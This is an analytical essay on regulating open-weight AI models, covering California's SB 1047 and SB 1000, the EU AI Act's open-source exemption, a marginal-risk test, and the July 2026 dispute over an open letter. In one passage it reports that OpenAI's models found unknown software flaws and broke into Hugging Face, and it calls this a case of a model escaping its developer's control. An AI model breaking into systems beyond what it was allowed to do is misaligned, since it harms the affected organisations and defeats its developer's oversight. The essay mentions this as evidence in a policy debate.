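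The amendments left a gap between the original developer and the person who modified the model. That person became a developer under the bill only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $139 million, as in the earlier example, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $42 million, so a company could spend $40 million changing somebody else's model without taking on a developer's duties. Read literally, the definition of a fine-tuned derivative also excluded changes that cost less than $10 million, although removing safeguards can cost much less. The testing requirement still covered some of those changes.

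Hyperdimensional's essay *SB 1047 is Amended* called the revised bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". Brooks (2024), then head of public policy at Stability AI, warned that the bill might discourage companies from publishing models that researchers and small businesses depend on. Stability AI publishes such models, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the concern was reasonable. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Volunteers could not have afforded to train these themselves, so they would have lost access to new ones if companies had stopped publishing them. Because the bill never took effect, nobody knows how many companies would have stopped.

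### Changes to California's bills in 2026

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires providers of operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this when a customer sets up an account. Many versions of Linux, a free operating system, come from small teams or volunteers and have no central accounts. According to Slater, legislators revised the rules to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

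This exemption would remove an unsuitable duty from volunteers, but it would also cover a large company that uses such a licence and does have central accounts. Slater argues for duties based on what each party knows and controls, not a blanket exemption for open software. By that standard, the large company should have to comply.

The dispute over SB 1000 concerned licences for AI models. An existing California law requires developers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000*, a developer that knew a licensee had removed the marking feature had to revoke the licensee's contract. The code-sharing platform GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for a change, objecting that open-source licences are meant to be permanent so that people can build on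 the software without fear of losing it. Someone who modified and deployed a model would also be directly subject to the law.

*GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026), a response from a free-software organization, disputes the legal argument. Some open licences let distributors add terms, and others already end when a user breaks them. Kühn points out that GitHub named no model that the law would block. He shows that open licences are not always permanent, but he concentrates on hosted services such as GitHub's own coding assistant. A duty to revoke licences could cause trouble for developers that publish weights, as Black Forest Labs does for image generators.

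Under the final law, enacted on 30 September, a developer that knows of a violation has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee doesn't, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. Developers do not have to look for violations. An open-weight developer can meet these duties without controlling someone else's copy, because they require it only to pass on what it knows.

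Open-weight developers won the argument over licences, but the same law removed an exemption for systems with fewer than a million monthly users. A volunteer who publishes a small image generator in California may now have to supply the hidden marks and a free tool for checking them. Developers can use someone else's tool, which should reduce the fixed compliance cost.

### Where the European exemption ends

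The EU's AI Act partly exempts general-purpose models released under a free and open-source licence. To qualify, people must be free to use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare the technical documents that regulators and companies building on the model would otherwise receive, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

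The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model has the same duties as a company that keeps its weights private, including reporting serious incidents, even though the developer may learn of those incidents only from the news.

A model that anyone can download may still not qualify for the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or requires large companies to ask for separate permission, or if the developer charges for it. A separate exemption for finished AI systems does not cover high-risk uses, so a company that builds hiring software on an open model must still meet the high-risk duties.

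The exemption therefore helps volunteers with small models most and large companies with frontier models least. It saves volunteers some paperwork, but they still need to know enough law to write a copyright policy.

### Both errors can cost more

Suppose a fault in a model would let criminals do $1 million of damage a week. A company that hosts the model finds the fault and fixes it after two weeks, so the missed harm costs $2 million. If the company had published the weights, criminals could keep using the faulty version until other defences could stop them a year later, at a cost of $52 million.

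If holding back the model unnecessarily would cost $5 million, then under the usual formula restricting the hosted version is worthwhile only if the probability of such a fault exceeds about 71%, compared with about 9% for the open version. Criminals could also remove an open model's safeguards, which makes the harm more likely. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, if the company lets them fine-tune it, but the company can stop offering that service.

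A false alarm can also cost more with open weights, because other people build on the model. If restricting the model would cost its developer and users $20 million instead of $5 million, the threshold rises to about 28%. This is still far below the threshold for the hosted model, so the regulator may have good reason to be stricter with the open version.

The public bears most of the missed harm. A volunteer who publishes a dangerous model is even less able to pay for a disaster than the firm with $50 million in assets, and victims may be unable to tell which copy did the damage.

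### The marginal-risk test

An estimate of an open model's marginal risk should count only the harm the model adds. Suppose 10 scams a year succeed using existing tools, and an open model would raise the number to 12. If each scam costs its victims $50,000, the model adds $100,000 of harm a year. Blaming the model for all 12 scams would raise the estimate to $600,000, and dismissing its effect because scams already exist would lower the estimate to zero.

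Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Measure the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

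They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six had not established how much danger the models added, which does not mean the models were safe. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the paper also includes a case in which the test went against open models.

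Open models let people without technical skill make sexual images of a particular real person without that person's consent, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Such images existed long before these models, and a bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them. Kapoor and colleagues still conclude that open models added considerable risk and that nobody could withdraw the models after release. They recommend acting against specially adapted versions and against the distribution of the images.

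By contrast, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open one.

SB 1047 contained a rough version of the same test. The bill did not count harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explains that this exclusion would not cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon, since an ordinary person couldn't do the same with a search engine.

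As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the test estimates the danger but does not weigh it against the benefits of release, and it can't account for risks that nobody has thought of.

### When open models are only months behind

The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by some months, but they can still help an attacker who could already buy access to a stronger model. Closed models come with filters and monitoring. Once an open model reaches the same level, an attacker can get the capability without them. An open model should therefore be compared with what a closed model will actually do for an attacker.

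The delay can still protect people. Suppose attackers with unrestricted access to a new hacking capability would do $20 million of damage a month, and defenders need 12 months from its first appearance to repair the affected software. Releasing an open model with that capability after seven months would allow $100 million of damage, compared with $200 million after two months and none after a year or more. This assumes that defenders use the time, but maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, by VulnCheck's count. If the danger were a pathogen and defences took three years, a seven-month delay would still leave the public exposed for 29 months.

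The low estimate for software flaws is probably out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws and broke into Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites the breach against the argument for keeping models closed, since it involved no open weights. The breach shows that a closed model can escape its developer's control, and also what people might soon do with an open model of similar ability. But Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack after commercial models refused to help.

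As releases accumulate, it gets harder to choose a baseline for judging the risk of a new open model. Suppose each of ten open models raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points over the one before. Each adds $20 million to the expected yearly cost, and together they add $200 million. A regulator that compares each model only with the last might approve all ten, even though the total increase would have justified stopping the series. Comparing the tenth model with a world without open models would also be misleading, because blocking it would not remove the other nine. A regulator deciding on one model can usefully compare it with what attackers would have if that model stayed private, but a decision about open models in general has to consider the whole series.

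### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, nearly matched the best American models, and US officials discussed restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and others published an open letter defending open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

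Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let small organizations use advanced AI without training their own, prevent dependence on one supplier and help defenders find flaws. The signatories admit that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They warn against premature restrictions and want rules that address demonstrated harms.

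Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected accusations that the company wanted to protect its closed models from competition. Anthropic's own statement calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese ones, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. It supports limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

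Anthropic also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly while a vaccine programme takes years. Neither side has enough evidence to assume who benefits more in every field, and Anthropic proposes testing to find out.

Critics focused on Anthropic's motives and consistency. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compares distillation to learning from published work and recalls that Anthropic built a library of pirated books. The Next Web points out that when the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other models already had the same capability. This marginal-risk argument is much like the one in the open letter. Anthropic could answer that Fable 5 had safeguards and that the company could withdraw it,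 as it did that month. But if Anthropic accepts the argument for its own model, it can't dismiss it for an open model that adds equally little.

The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. The State of AI notes that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and Microsoft hosts both open and closed models. Both sides say they want targeted rules on distillation, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised by the letter's defence of the technique. A broad ban would hurt small developers who use distillation because they can't afford to train a strong model from scratch.

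The hardest question about Anthropic's proposal is what happens after a test. Suppose an open and a closed model can both help make a weapon when they have no safeguards. The closed model might pass because its developer filters requests, while the open one fails because users can remove the filter. A rule that requires both to pass the same test could therefore ban the most capable open models without mentioning them. The ban would be justified if the danger is real and there is no safer way to publish the models. Anthropic cites research on training methods that might make publishing them safer.

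Anthropic also accepts that testing would have to be global. If China did not take part, American developers might have to withhold models no stronger than Chinese ones that anyone could download. Withholding them would reduce competition while giving the public little protection.

### Who loses from a needless restriction

Suppose 2,000 small firms each spend $500 a month running a free model, and the cheapest hosted substitute costs $1,500 a month. A needless ban on the model would cost the firms $24 million a year in total, while its publisher, which charged nothing, would lose no sales. Some of the $24 million would become revenue for hosting companies, so society would lose less than the firms. Most of the firms couldn't afford to train a replacement. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing time to train Meta's Llama 2 models, which are modest by today's standards, cost about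 $6 million.

If open-weight models were restricted, some users could not easily switch to closed ones. A hospital may be unable to send patients' records to an outside company. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, and those who want to repeat an experiment need the same version, which a closed developer may have retired. Some of this is safety research, so a needless restriction could also make later harms harder to prevent.

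In poorer countries, the price of hosted models matters more. A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.4% of a $5,000 monthly income and 10% of a $200 one. Open weights also let local developers improve a model in languages that its original developer neglected. Many people lack the hardware to run a strong model, so much of the benefit depends on local companies and universities that can run it for them. Foreign users also gain some security because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, whereas they lost access to Fable 5 in June.

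Who would gain from a restriction depends on whose models it covered. Closed developers would gain from a ban on all capable open models. If the United States restricted only American open models, Chinese developers would gain, and Masnick fears that the next generation of software would be built on their models. A ban on Chinese models would help American companies, whether or not they publish weights.

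Large publishers and volunteers need different treatment. A company such as Meta can pay for tests before release, and it may profit indirectly from weights it gives away. Volunteers don't have that revenue. As Slater emphasizes, they also lack the lawyers and technical experts to take part when legislators write the rules. They are unlikely to train a frontier model, since 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million at the earlier price, so rules for frontier models would mostly affect them through the companies whose models they adapt.

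Legislators could require large publishers to test their models and commercial hosts to act on abuse they can see, while asking volunteers only to document their changes and report known problems. This would match each party's duty to what it can control. None of them could control a copy on a criminal's own computer, so protection against that copy would still depend on testing before release and on the defences of potential victims.
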